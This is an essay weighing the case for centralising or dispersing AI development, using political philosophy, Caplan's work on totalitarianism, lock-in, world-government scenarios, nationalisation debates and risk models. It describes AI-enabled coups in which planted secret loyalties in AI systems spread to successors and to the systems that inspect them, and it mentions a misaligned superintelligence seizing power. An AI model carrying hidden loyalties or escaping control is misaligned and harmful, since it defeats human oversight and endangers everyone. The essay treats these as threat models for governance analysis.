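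Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether powerful AI removes Hayek's obstacle to central planning. They think it could do so in two ways: by turning unspoken local knowledge into data that can travel, and by letting a headquarters process far more data. Their model compares central with local ownership of the assets of a business that has a headquarters and N similar local managers. As long as local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, local ownership is better. Once it can, central ownership is sure to be better if

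λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In the model, λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the assets jointly, α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters, and K is the number of local operations that headquarters can process. With ten managers and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 6.2 for central ownership to be guaranteed to be better if headquarters can process only two operations. If it can process all ten, λ has to exceed only 1.24.

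Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe a similar case from before modern AI. Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers then took over from local ones in deciding what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, for instance where situations are too rare to have left much data, signals take too long to arrive, or people insist on a human judge. But they expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy. They also say that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. This exception is more important than it looks, because an intelligence explosion would be extremely turbulent.

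In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that the same technology could disperse decisions. Staff at a café chain's headquarters have unspoken knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give that knowledge to a café owner, who would then no longer need the chain. He says this depends on wide access to AI, and that competition between several models would limit their developers' power to centralise. He also warns that wide access could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier.

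Hayek's claim that central planning is impossible therefore looks much weaker against a planner with superhuman AI. It would be weakest if nobody else had such AI. If millions of people and firms had it too, they would keep creating unforeseen situations that the planner would have to learn about. Better data collection may also never reveal what Hayek called "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", because people often discover what they want only when they have to choose.

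The alternative to a planner may not be the market that Hayek had in mind. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* points out that large companies whose business is centralising information lead the development of AI, so markets may stop making much use of dispersed knowledge. Someone who opposes a state project on Hayek's grounds should also be uneasy about a private oligopoly.

### Learning from mistakes

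In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues for "experiments in living" because people are fallible, including about how to live. A society that lets people live in different ways learns more than a uniform one about which ways work, and its members can copy the successes and avoid the failures. Mill also holds that society may interfere with conduct that harms others. His argument therefore supports letting a community raise its children with or without AI tutors, but not letting a company run an experiment that could kill people who never agreed to take part.

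Access to AI would not by itself secure the variety that Mill wanted. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that a system can serve many users, produce many outputs and collect many preferences and still impose one way of understanding the world on all its users. It favours letting affected communities help define the criteria developers use to judge a system, and keeping disagreement visible. A sole developer could choose to do this, while several competing companies might all train their models to the same narrow standard.

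According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper asked how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much harm. He thought political theorists had wasted effort on asking who should rule. He valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) quotes him describing the most fundamental problem of politics as "the control of the controller".

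Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, watch what happens and adjust, which he called piecemeal social engineering. When planners remake a whole society at once, nobody can tell which change had which effect. Such a plan also needs concentrated power, and rulers who have it tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong. This argument supports protecting independent critics and the public's ability to dismiss whoever is in charge. Having several AI developers helps to the extent that they expose one another's faults, but a single project could also meet these aims if outsiders could inspect it and voters could close it.

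Popper's method of trial and error works only if people can learn from an error and try again, which they could not do if they lost control of a superintelligence for good. The method is therefore limited to steps that people can reverse. This restriction applies to both sides of the dispute. It rules out a training run that might produce an AI nobody could contain, as well as giving all advanced AI to a singleton, an authority that nobody could remove, because that would be an irreversible experiment on the whole of society. A national project is risky too, but it is reversible as long as a legislature can still dissolve it.

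Popper's method is less helpful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Cornelissen argues that Popper's "scientific" conception of rationality can account for the choice of means but not of ends. Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to escape control, but their expertise cannot settle whether a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking for cures that would save millions of lives.

### Rival powers and overlapping authorities

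James Madison gave an answer to Popper's question in *Federalist* 51 (1788), where he defended the proposed American constitution on the assumption that officials would be ambitious. Elections were the primary control on them, but he thought experience had shown "the necessity of auxiliary precautions". He therefore argued that the constitution should give officials in each branch of government the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that the public would not have to rely on officials' virtue.

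Madison argued for many independent political powers and did not discuss how many organisations should build a technology. A single AI project could in principle be compatible with his argument if the legislature, the courts and the state governments could each obstruct the project's misuse. But advanced AI could take away their ability to do so. For example, a committee with weak AI may be unable to judge what a project with far stronger AI tells it. These bodies would then need strong AI of their own, and they could hardly trust it if it came from the project they were supposed to check. Madison's argument might therefore require at least two builders.

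The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share fisheries, forests and irrigation water often manage them well through overlapping bodies, each with authority at its own scale, without private owners or a central ministry. She called such arrangements polycentric. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the idea to AI. It claims that overlapping jurisdictions can find suitable rules sooner by trying out different ones, and that anyone who wants to capture the system has to overcome several vetoes instead of one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the political scientist James Scott's finding that centrally designed schemes fail when they suppress practical local knowledge, a point close to Hayek's.

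This tradition defends a variety of authorities, with room for some central ones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which draws on Ostrom and on American federalism, proposes that treaties and standards bodies coordinate states on existential risks and basic rights while leaving them free to differ on the rest. Alex Chalmers makes a similar division in an essay excerpted in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs*. Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would govern the uses of AI that they understand, and states would handle a few larger problems, such as the security of frontier models' parameters. Chalmers concedes that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few laboratories, but thinks they could make the laboratories accountable to many authorities.

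The division is necessary because bad rules on AI, unlike those in Ostrom's cases, can do harm far beyond the place that adopts them. A village that adopts bad fishing rules ruins its own fishery, and its neighbours learn from it, whereas a country with lax rules on AI could endanger everyone. The more jurisdictions set their own rules, the more likely one of them is to be lax. Polycentric government suits harms that stay roughly where they start, such as those from a biased hiring system or a bad AI tutor. For an AI that could escape control, all the authorities need to enforce the same minimum standard, even if each does so in its own way.

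### Dynamism and stasis

Toner connects several of these arguments using two terms from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Dynamism is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". Stasis is a regulated, engineered world that values stability and control. Toner thinks this contrast explains hostility to AI safety better than the usual charge that its advocates dislike technology or fear all risk, since many advocates like technology and long-shot bets.

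She does not think AI safety is inherently stasist, but she sees stasist tendencies in it. One example is the effort to keep dangerous technology in few hands. Another is the short-lived 2023 campaign for licences to train frontier models. Participants in workshops she helped to organise that August judged licensing unfeasible, at least at the time. A third is the practice of asking people for their "theory of victory", a desired end state to plan backwards from. Nearly all the theories she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and they usually put off the question of what happens next.

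Postrel gives five marks of dynamist rules, and Toner matches them with existing ideas in AI policy:

| Dynamist rules | AI policies that fit |
|---|---|
| let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge | transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | none named |
| permit credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments | transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits |
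| protect criticism, competition and feedback | transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| set a framework in which people can create nested, competing sets of more specific rules | independent audits |

Toner makes an exception for the most capable models, which she thinks should face some precautionary friction before open release. She also favours developing defensive technologies early, though she cannot say which of Postrel's marks this fits. A single government project could adopt much of the right-hand column by publishing its test results, protecting its whistleblowers and admitting auditors, but it could not offer competition between developers.

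The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim for dispersal. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety comes from one superintelligence that trustworthy people have designed well, with a "Plural" world, where it comes from almost everyone having powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, but thinks that billions of people with powerful AI would make it more resilient. He argues that past technologies, from the printing press to the mobile phone, improved life on the whole despite their harms, while excessive concentration of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who would give up the plural world, and that hypothetical dangers do not meet it.

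Wide access gives security only if defence can keep up with attack. Software owners can use a widely available model that finds flaws to repair their software, but if everyone has a model that designs biological viruses, an attacker can release one long before most people have a vaccine. A commenter on Naam's essay makes the point by imagining a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

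Naam's appeal to history is also weaker than he suggests. Nobody would have survived to record a technology that killed everyone, so a good record so far is weak evidence about technologies that might. There is historical evidence that concentrated power can lead to mass killing. But the dictatorships of the last century fell or changed, so a permanent one, like runaway AI, would be unprecedented.

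A more basic reply to both Postrel and Naam is that open experiment works only if civilisation survives its errors. Evolution can improve a species through random mutations, most of them useless or harmful, because a bad mutation normally kills an individual, not the species. Postrel's rules also take time to work. People can make lasting commitments and compare competing frameworks only while their surroundings stay fairly predictable. If AI changed the economy and the balance of military power every few months, people would struggle to do either, even if nobody died. Restricting the freedom of a few AI companies might therefore preserve dynamism in the rest of society.

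Toner largely accepts this. She writes that AI could end a dynamic future through misuse or loss of control, and that a thriving economy run by AI, with people dead or powerless, would not count as dynamism. But she also thinks that avoiding those outcomes by massively concentrating power would not be a success. The premise supports her here, because a permanent dictatorship would end the experiment as surely as extinction would. It justifies whatever control is needed to keep society able to correct itself, as long as that control doesn't take this ability away.

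### Reasons that do not depend on results

If a single well-meaning authority had AI good enough to gather all the local knowledge it needed and to foresee its own mistakes, the arguments of Hayek, Popper and Madison against it would mostly no longer apply. Three other arguments would be almost unaffected.

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* argues that people rightly value many things, and that these sometimes conflict, as liberty can with equality or justice with generosity. These values can't all be measured on one scale, so choosing between them is not a calculation that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". A superhuman AI could predict the results of each choice far better than any person, but on Berlin's view it could not discover the correct ranking of those results, because there isn't one. People have to choose, and their freedom to do so is valuable in itself, even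 when someone else could choose more cleverly.

Berlin blames much of history's political killing on the belief that all values can ultimately be reconciled, and he includes the happiness of future generations among the ideals for which people have sacrificed the living. His warning should trouble anyone who would accept any present loss of liberty to secure a perfect future with AI. It has less force against someone who only wants to prevent extinction, which does not require a perfect society. Berlin also says that people must weigh liberty against other values, including security, so his pluralism counts against centralisation without forbidding it.

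John Rawls argues in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason honestly still reach different religious and moral views, because the evidence is complex and their lives have differed. In his view, a state could keep them all to one doctrine only by oppression, so it should justify its basic rules with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their doctrine. If a billion people took advice from one AI, whoever set its values would come close to imposing a doctrine, even if that doctrine were benign. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to help people flourish, but in *Positive Alignment* (2026) they see this danger in their own proposal. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others define for users, and they want many legitimate centres of oversight.

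Rawls's argument does not require many developers, since a single developer could let each community shape its own version of a model within common limits. The argument also makes some safety rules easy to defend. Nearly every doctrine gives its followers a reason to want humanity to survive, so almost all of them could accept a ban on training AI that nobody can control. Permanent control of AI by one government would be much harder to justify to people with good reason to distrust that government.

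Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) makes the most direct objection to a single benevolent authority. Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master's mood lasts, and he has to keep the master well disposed. Pettit concludes that freedom means not being subject to another person's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. Berlin reports a similar thought from Benjamin Constant, who held that how much authority anyone should have matters more than who holds it.

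A benevolent singleton would be a kind master to everybody, but a good record would not meet Pettit's objection, which concerns what the singleton could do if it changed its mind. A private company can be a master too, if people's livelihoods depend on a model that the company can withdraw at will. Pettit's argument therefore favours power that the people under it can contest and overturn, or in Chalmers's phrase, power "answerable to more than one authority at a time". It does not by itself favour five companies over one public project.

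A public project bound by law might meet that standard better than five unregulated companies would, provided that courts and voters could still overrule it once it had superintelligence. Whether they could, and whether the project would govern well, are both questions of fact. But evidence that it would govern well would not satisfy someone who objects to depending on its goodwill.

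## How dangerous is concentrated power itself?

Courts and voters can overrule a government today partly because it needs so many people to carry out its orders. A president who ignores the judges still has to find soldiers to clear the streets, clerks to strike opponents off the payroll and engineers to keep the power running, and some of them will refuse. Advanced AI could do all these jobs, and the result could be disastrous even if it worked as intended, because the more faithfully it obeyed its owners, the more dangerous they could become.

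### A coup that needs few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The group might be officers, politicians or the leaders of an AI company.

First, AI replaces the people who can now stop a coup by refusing to take part. Suppose a plot needs twenty officers and officials, and each has an independent 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all twenty go along is about 1%. If obedient AI systems take over fifteen of the jobs, the plot's chance of success rises to about 33%. Real officers don't decide independently. They tend to back whichever side they expect to win, so a few early refusals can make a coup fail, and an automated force might produce none. Developers could build AI that refuses illegal orders. But while a human soldier can refuse without anyone having planned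 for it, someone would have to design an AI's refusals, and the designer might be the organisation those refusals are meant to restrain.

Second, an AI system could have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the law or its official owner while serving one person. Anyone with enough control over its training might plant one. If AI systems then did most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on, including to the systems that inspect others for disloyalty. Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter would not need to corrupt a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest stayed in barracks. If a single developer supplied all of an army's AI, one act of tampering could reach every system, whereas an army that bought from three developers could at least use one developer's systems to inspect another's.

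The third is exclusive access. A few people inside a project could use models far ahead of anything their opponents have to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. Conspirators have always needed more people to do more, but each recruit might talk. A million copies of an expert AI would let them do more without recruiting anyone. An intelligence explosion would make exclusive access more valuable, because a lead of a few months could then equal years of progress at today's pace.

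No coup of this kind has happened, and the case for worrying about one depends on capabilities that AI does not yet have. The weakest step in the argument is probably the automated army, which would take years to build and would be hard to hide. A head of government who already commands the army has an easier route. Without deploying troops, he could use AI to monitor his opponents, weaken the courts, and staff ministries with systems loyal to him.

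A human coup would also make loss of control over AI more likely. Plotters who relied on AI because they could not trust other people would have few people left to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power from the plotters just after helping them seize it.

A dominant AGI project could be dangerous even if its founders meant well. Some critics compare such a project to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its bearer enormous power and corrupts even those who take it up to do good. People behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, leave them or stop dealing with them. A project that no longer needed anyone would escape these pressures, and it would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Choosing trustworthy founders is therefore a weak safeguard, since they may change or be replaced.

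### Why it might last

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that we can expect an AI-assisted tyranny to end just because past dictatorships did. He distinguishes ordinary authoritarian government, which has often been durable, from totalitarian government, which tries to remake human nature and killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, but Caplan sees little sign that misrule brought them down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, which had no serious opposition at home.

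Succession undid the other two. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms ran out of control. Caplan thinks such successors usually softened because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A regime can stop its future leaders from seeing them by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but then it cannot borrow ideas, and it falls behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

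A totalitarian world government, like any bad singleton, would escape this dilemma because it would have no neighbours. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian blocs would be nearly as stable. He is less worried about surveillance than one might expect, because past totalitarian regimes already controlled their populations well enough. The threat to them came from hidden sceptics at the top, so he fears technologies that would expose or prevent these sceptics, such as brain scans and genetic selection, or that would keep one leader alive indefinitely. A ruler could use AI to address the threat more directly, by leaving power to a system that shares his aims and never ages.

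Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years, and then lasts for a thousand or more, at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gives the world at most a one-in-five chance of uniting, since a greater chance would push the total above 5%. He admits they are guesses. They rest on a handful of regimes, and he notes that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one observation. Still, his estimate is 250 times higher in the second case than in the first, so much of his worry seems to come from the loss of other independent countries. A national AI project would leave those countries in place, at least at first.

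Caplan also argues that in totalitarian states, drawing attention to a looming disaster comes close to dissent, so bad news is slow to reach the ruler. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI project in such a state might concentrate resources very effectively, but its staff might fail to tell the ruler that the latest model was unsafe.

Some later writers consider periods much longer than a thousand years. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* concedes that the idea of societies staying stable for billions of years is a weak point in the blog's argument for the importance of this century. No in-depth technical report supported the idea at the time. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman then wrote one, *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which examines what makes institutions drift from their original purposes and whether AGI could prevent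 that drift.

An institution's aims can change because leaders die, successors hold different values, and later generations disagree about what the founders meant. AGI might solve all three problems. Digital systems can store a detailed record of someone's values, or even a working copy of their mind, in many places and correct any copying errors. AI officials could consult that record in new cases, and other AI systems could check that they were still following it. Rebellion and conquest would still be threats, but an institution with overwhelming military and economic power could defend itself against both. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

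Their conclusion is about what would become possible, and it depends on people learning to give AI stable aims, which nobody can yet do reliably, and on somebody wanting to freeze a set of values. A dictator might prefer to stay free to change his mind, but that would help his subjects little, and he could still lock in his own rule without fixing anything else. Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a constitution that guaranteed everyone's rights, but a group that had just seized power would be a poor choice to write it.

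In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states, even at the risk of war, to their merger under one power. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed what was good in people before collapsing into anarchy. He favoured a federation of free states instead. The Cato Institute adds that voters, already poorly informed in national democracies, would be worse informed in a global one. AI strengthens Kant's warning, because a despotism run by AI officials need not grow weaker with distance and so might never collapse.

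### From AI project to world government

Caplan thought it highly implausible that one country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. He expected any world government to begin democratically and perhaps decay later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a faster route, in which the first project to build AGI becomes the de facto world government.

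The argument assumes that people can make AGI follow instructions. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over what those instructions are. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might control systems able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board could still hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but it alone would decide whether to do so.

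Whether a project could get that far depends on three features of the intelligence explosion. It has to be fast, or rivals will catch up while the lead is still small. It has to be sustained, or the leader's AI will be better than everyone else's but not overwhelmingly so. And it has to be concentrated, meaning that the project doesn't need outsiders to complete it. If each step needed more chips from factories in other countries, those countries could demand a share of control. Forethought says only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. Even that possibility is enough to make how an AI project is governed a matter of world politics.

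The note recommends six features for the project, with the reservation that the prospect of world government makes each of them more desirable than it would otherwise be, not desirable all things considered:

- A government should lead the project.
- Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.
- Those governments should be democracies.
- The founding agreement should be temporary, with a binding date for renegotiation, because people will understand the problem better later.
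- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small states do not get disproportionate power. Fixing the shares would stop a country from gaining votes by rapidly multiplying its citizens, who might be digital.
- Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty.

Limiting the project to democracies would exclude billions of people, and Forethought defends this partly with arithmetic. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. Avoiding autocracy therefore matters much more for moral diversity than including everybody. Forethought also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or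 the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

Counting people by orders of magnitude is a poor measure of diversity. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would be only three orders of magnitude above a dictator, yet they would probably hold most of the world's common moral views, while a hundred million people from countries with similar histories might lack several. The arithmetic supports the claim that autocracy is the worst case, but it gives much less reason to think that leaving out most of humanity would matter little.

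The recommendations also involve a trade-off, which the note partly acknowledges. A private company is the least likely of the candidates to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more force and can take it over. A national project has no state above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain and most of the strong democracies would face the weakest outside checks. Sharing control among governments therefore makes domination more likely, though less likely to be autocratic. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely domination was in the first place, and on whether the members could still restrain one another once they needed nothing from outside the coalition.

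### Is the state or the company the worse master?

In 2026 politicians took up this question. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders asked who will own and control the future that AI creates. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that President Trump had hinted at support for public stakes, while David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, warned against nationalisation.

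Spencer Ackerman would go furthest. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls ownership of AI "a sovereignty question" and would have the government take ownership without paying the companies. It would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman objects that a few unaccountable people are making decisions about everyone's safety. He says that a draft bill promoted by Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do $1 billion of damage. He adds that the public cannot see inside the laboratories, so it cannot tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to impress investors.

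The history of the companies gives this complaint some support. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies feared what corporations would do with AI and presented themselves as uniquely trustworthy. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives then turned both companies towards protecting investors' money. Much the same could happen to a public project whose founders meant well.

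Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Yet his proposal to confiscate it under a defence law would give the technology to the executive branch, which already commands the army and the intelligence agencies. The president could end up controlling the technology even if the people were sovereign in theory. The proposal therefore addresses the danger of a company becoming too powerful much better than the danger of a president becoming too powerful.

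Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition, and that both would have officials choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Michael Bloomberg, in a column quoted by Fortune (2026), warns that a government that owns shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest, because it starts to want profits from the companies it regulates. He expects "cronyism", and propaganda that would "make George Orwell blush".

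These objections apply more to some kinds of ownership than others. A public fund that held half the shares and never voted would give citizens money without giving officials control of the models, though it would still tempt the government to protect the companies' profits. Direct control would restrain the companies more but be much more dangerous, because officials could tell the AI what to do. Neither arrangement would make rulers depend again on the consent of workers and soldiers. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) makes a similar point from the left, describing AI as a weapon designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and arguing that changing its owner would not alter that.

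Supporters of nationalisation often compare AI with nuclear technology. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that guards can fence a reactor and inspectors can look for diverted uranium, whereas AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across borders. He accepts that the comparison has some force for the most capable models, but says it has none for the thousands of firms that build applications on them. This narrows the dispute to the most capable models, since concern about coups gives little reason for the state to own a company that makes a delivery app.

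Forethought argues that, for the most capable models, companies are the wrong bodies to hold political power. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for that role. An AGI loyal to a chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. One loyal to the company's formal structure would be somewhat safer, but the chief executive might still deceive the board, collude with it, or ignore it once he had AGI. Even if the structure held, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Democratic government has at least restrained rulers before. Forethought also expects the state to step in anyway if a private project gets close to AGI, and thinks a hurried takeover would be worse than a prepared one.

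This argument is good when applied to a company that has already become more powerful than the state, but weaker for the years before that, when the company still answers to courts, regulators and police. A president who controlled the only AI project would answer to fewer people and command an army. Private ownership therefore looks safer while the state can still enforce its laws, and more dangerous once it can't. The most dangerous arrangement is a single project that takes orders from one person, whether that person is a president or a chief executive.

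### Losing control with nobody in charge

Having many separate AI projects would not by itself keep people in control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence without a coup, a rogue AI or any plan. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they expect institutions to have less reason to act on what people want.

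Competition drives the process. A company that keeps its human staff loses to one that replaces them with cheaper AI. As wages shrink, ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending, and markets produce less of what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to fear from discontented citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. The changes reinforce each other, since firms that gain economic power can use it to influence the laws and public opinion that might have slowed them down. Every step could be legal and look sensible to whoever took it.

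People would still have votes and property, and honest AI advisers might warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property protect people only as well as institutions enforce them. It is uncertain how quickly those institutions would stop enforcing them. Democracies still look after pensioners, who do not work or fight, but pensioners also have children, neighbours and votes in a society that depends on human labour.

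This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that competition alone will protect people, but it is less clearly an argument for consolidation. Merging the developers would not stop ministries and businesses from replacing their staff, and the owner of the merged project would also need people less each year. The remedy would have to be a limit on how far institutions may do without people, binding on all competitors so that none gained by ignoring it. A government could impose such a limit on five developers just as it could on one.

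A misaligned superintelligence that took over the world would concentrate power more completely than any dictator, with no human subordinates to disobey it and no human heir to reform its rule. Anyone who opposes centralising AI development because it concentrates power must therefore also weigh the chance that centralising would prevent such a takeover.

Experts rate power centralisation about as severe as the other leading risks from AI. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity if organisations and governments carry on as usual, at 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities,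 competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, against 17% for competitive dynamics. The power centralisation category covered much more than permanent tyranny. It included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The experts' estimates of how much precautions would help are more informative. They expected practical, affordable precautions to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition to 7%, but the chance of one from centralised power only to 11%. One participant's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which gives them still more power, and that technical measures alone can hardly reverse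 this.

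## How do beliefs about existential risk change the balance?

The specialists in that survey gave centralised power and competition almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. To decide whether to merge its AI companies, a government would also have to know how much a merger would change each danger, and how much worse extinction is than a lasting dictatorship. A simple calculation shows which of these questions matter most and to whom.

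### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Let c be the chance of extinction or AI takeover. Let g be the chance that people who avoid both end up under a lasting tyranny. Let t be the value of life under that tyranny, on a scale where extinction scores 0 and a free future scores 1. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − c) × (1 − g(1 − t)).

The first bracket is the chance that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. The second is the average value of the future if that happens. If g is 5% and t is 0.2, the second bracket is 0.96. If centralising AI development raises g to 20%, because fewer people can stop whoever runs the only project, the second bracket falls to 0.84.

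Centralising raises the value of the future from 0.480 to 0.504 for someone who thinks it would cut c from 50% to 40%, but lowers it from 0.864 to 0.773 for someone who thinks it would cut c from 10% to 8%. The pessimist gets a larger cut in percentage points (10 rather than 2) and also loses less from the extra danger of tyranny, because there is only about an even chance that anyone will be alive to suffer it.

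With these values of g and t, centralising is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of survival by at least 0.96/0.84, or 8/7, so c has to fall by at least (1 − c)/7. The table shows the required cut in c for these values and for a much milder tyranny, with t at 0.9.

| c before centralising | Cut needed if t = 0.2 | Cut needed if t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 points | 0.02 points |
| 90% | 1.4 points | 0.15 points |
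| 50% | 7.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 25% | 10.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 12.5% | 12.5 points (all of it) | 1.3 points |
| 10% | no cut is enough | 1.4 points |
| 1% | no cut is enough | no cut is enough |

If t is 0.2 and c is below 12.5%, centralising is the worse choice even if it reduces c to zero. If t is 0.9, that threshold falls to about 1.5%. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about centralising, because one imagines a tyranny like Stalin's and the other a comfortable, paternalistic state. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction would give t a negative value, and at t = −1 the threshold rises to 33%.

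All this assumes that centralising lowers c. If centralising instead provokes a rival power into racing and raises c from 50% to 55%, the value of the future falls from 0.480 to 0.378. The proportional loss is greater when c is already high. A rise from 90% to 95% would cut the value from 0.096 to 0.042.

The model treats tyranny as something that happens only after people have survived AI, though a tyrant might lose control of their own AI systems. It also measures extinction and oppression on a single scale, which some people reject.

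### What experts estimate

Surveys give values of c on both sides of these thresholds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers reports a median estimate of 5% for something like human extinction, though one of the survey's four versions of the question produced a median of 10%. At 5%, centralising cannot be worthwhile if t is 0.2, and if t is 0.9 it would have to cut the risk by about one and a half percentage points.

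The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a panel that answered in May and June. Panel members estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains only a capable assistant, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

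Some well-known estimates are higher but cover all causes, not just AI. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several in *High risk, low reward*. Toby Ord gives a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilisational collapse by then. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then.

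None of these figures measures c exactly, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and an AI could take over without killing that many people. The figures also depend on who is asked. People who work on existential risk mostly do so because they already thought it was large, while people who build AI for a living have reasons to think their work is safe. Neither group has a checkable record of forecasting extinctions.

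In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe should not guide policy at all. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

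This is a good reason to distrust any policy that is justified only if c is 15% rather than 10%, but not a good reason to treat c as zero. A government that leaves its AI companies separate is also acting on a view of how dangerous they are, even if it never writes down an estimate.

People seem to disagree mainly about what will happen, and much less about what would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opponents differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely disagreed about present facts.

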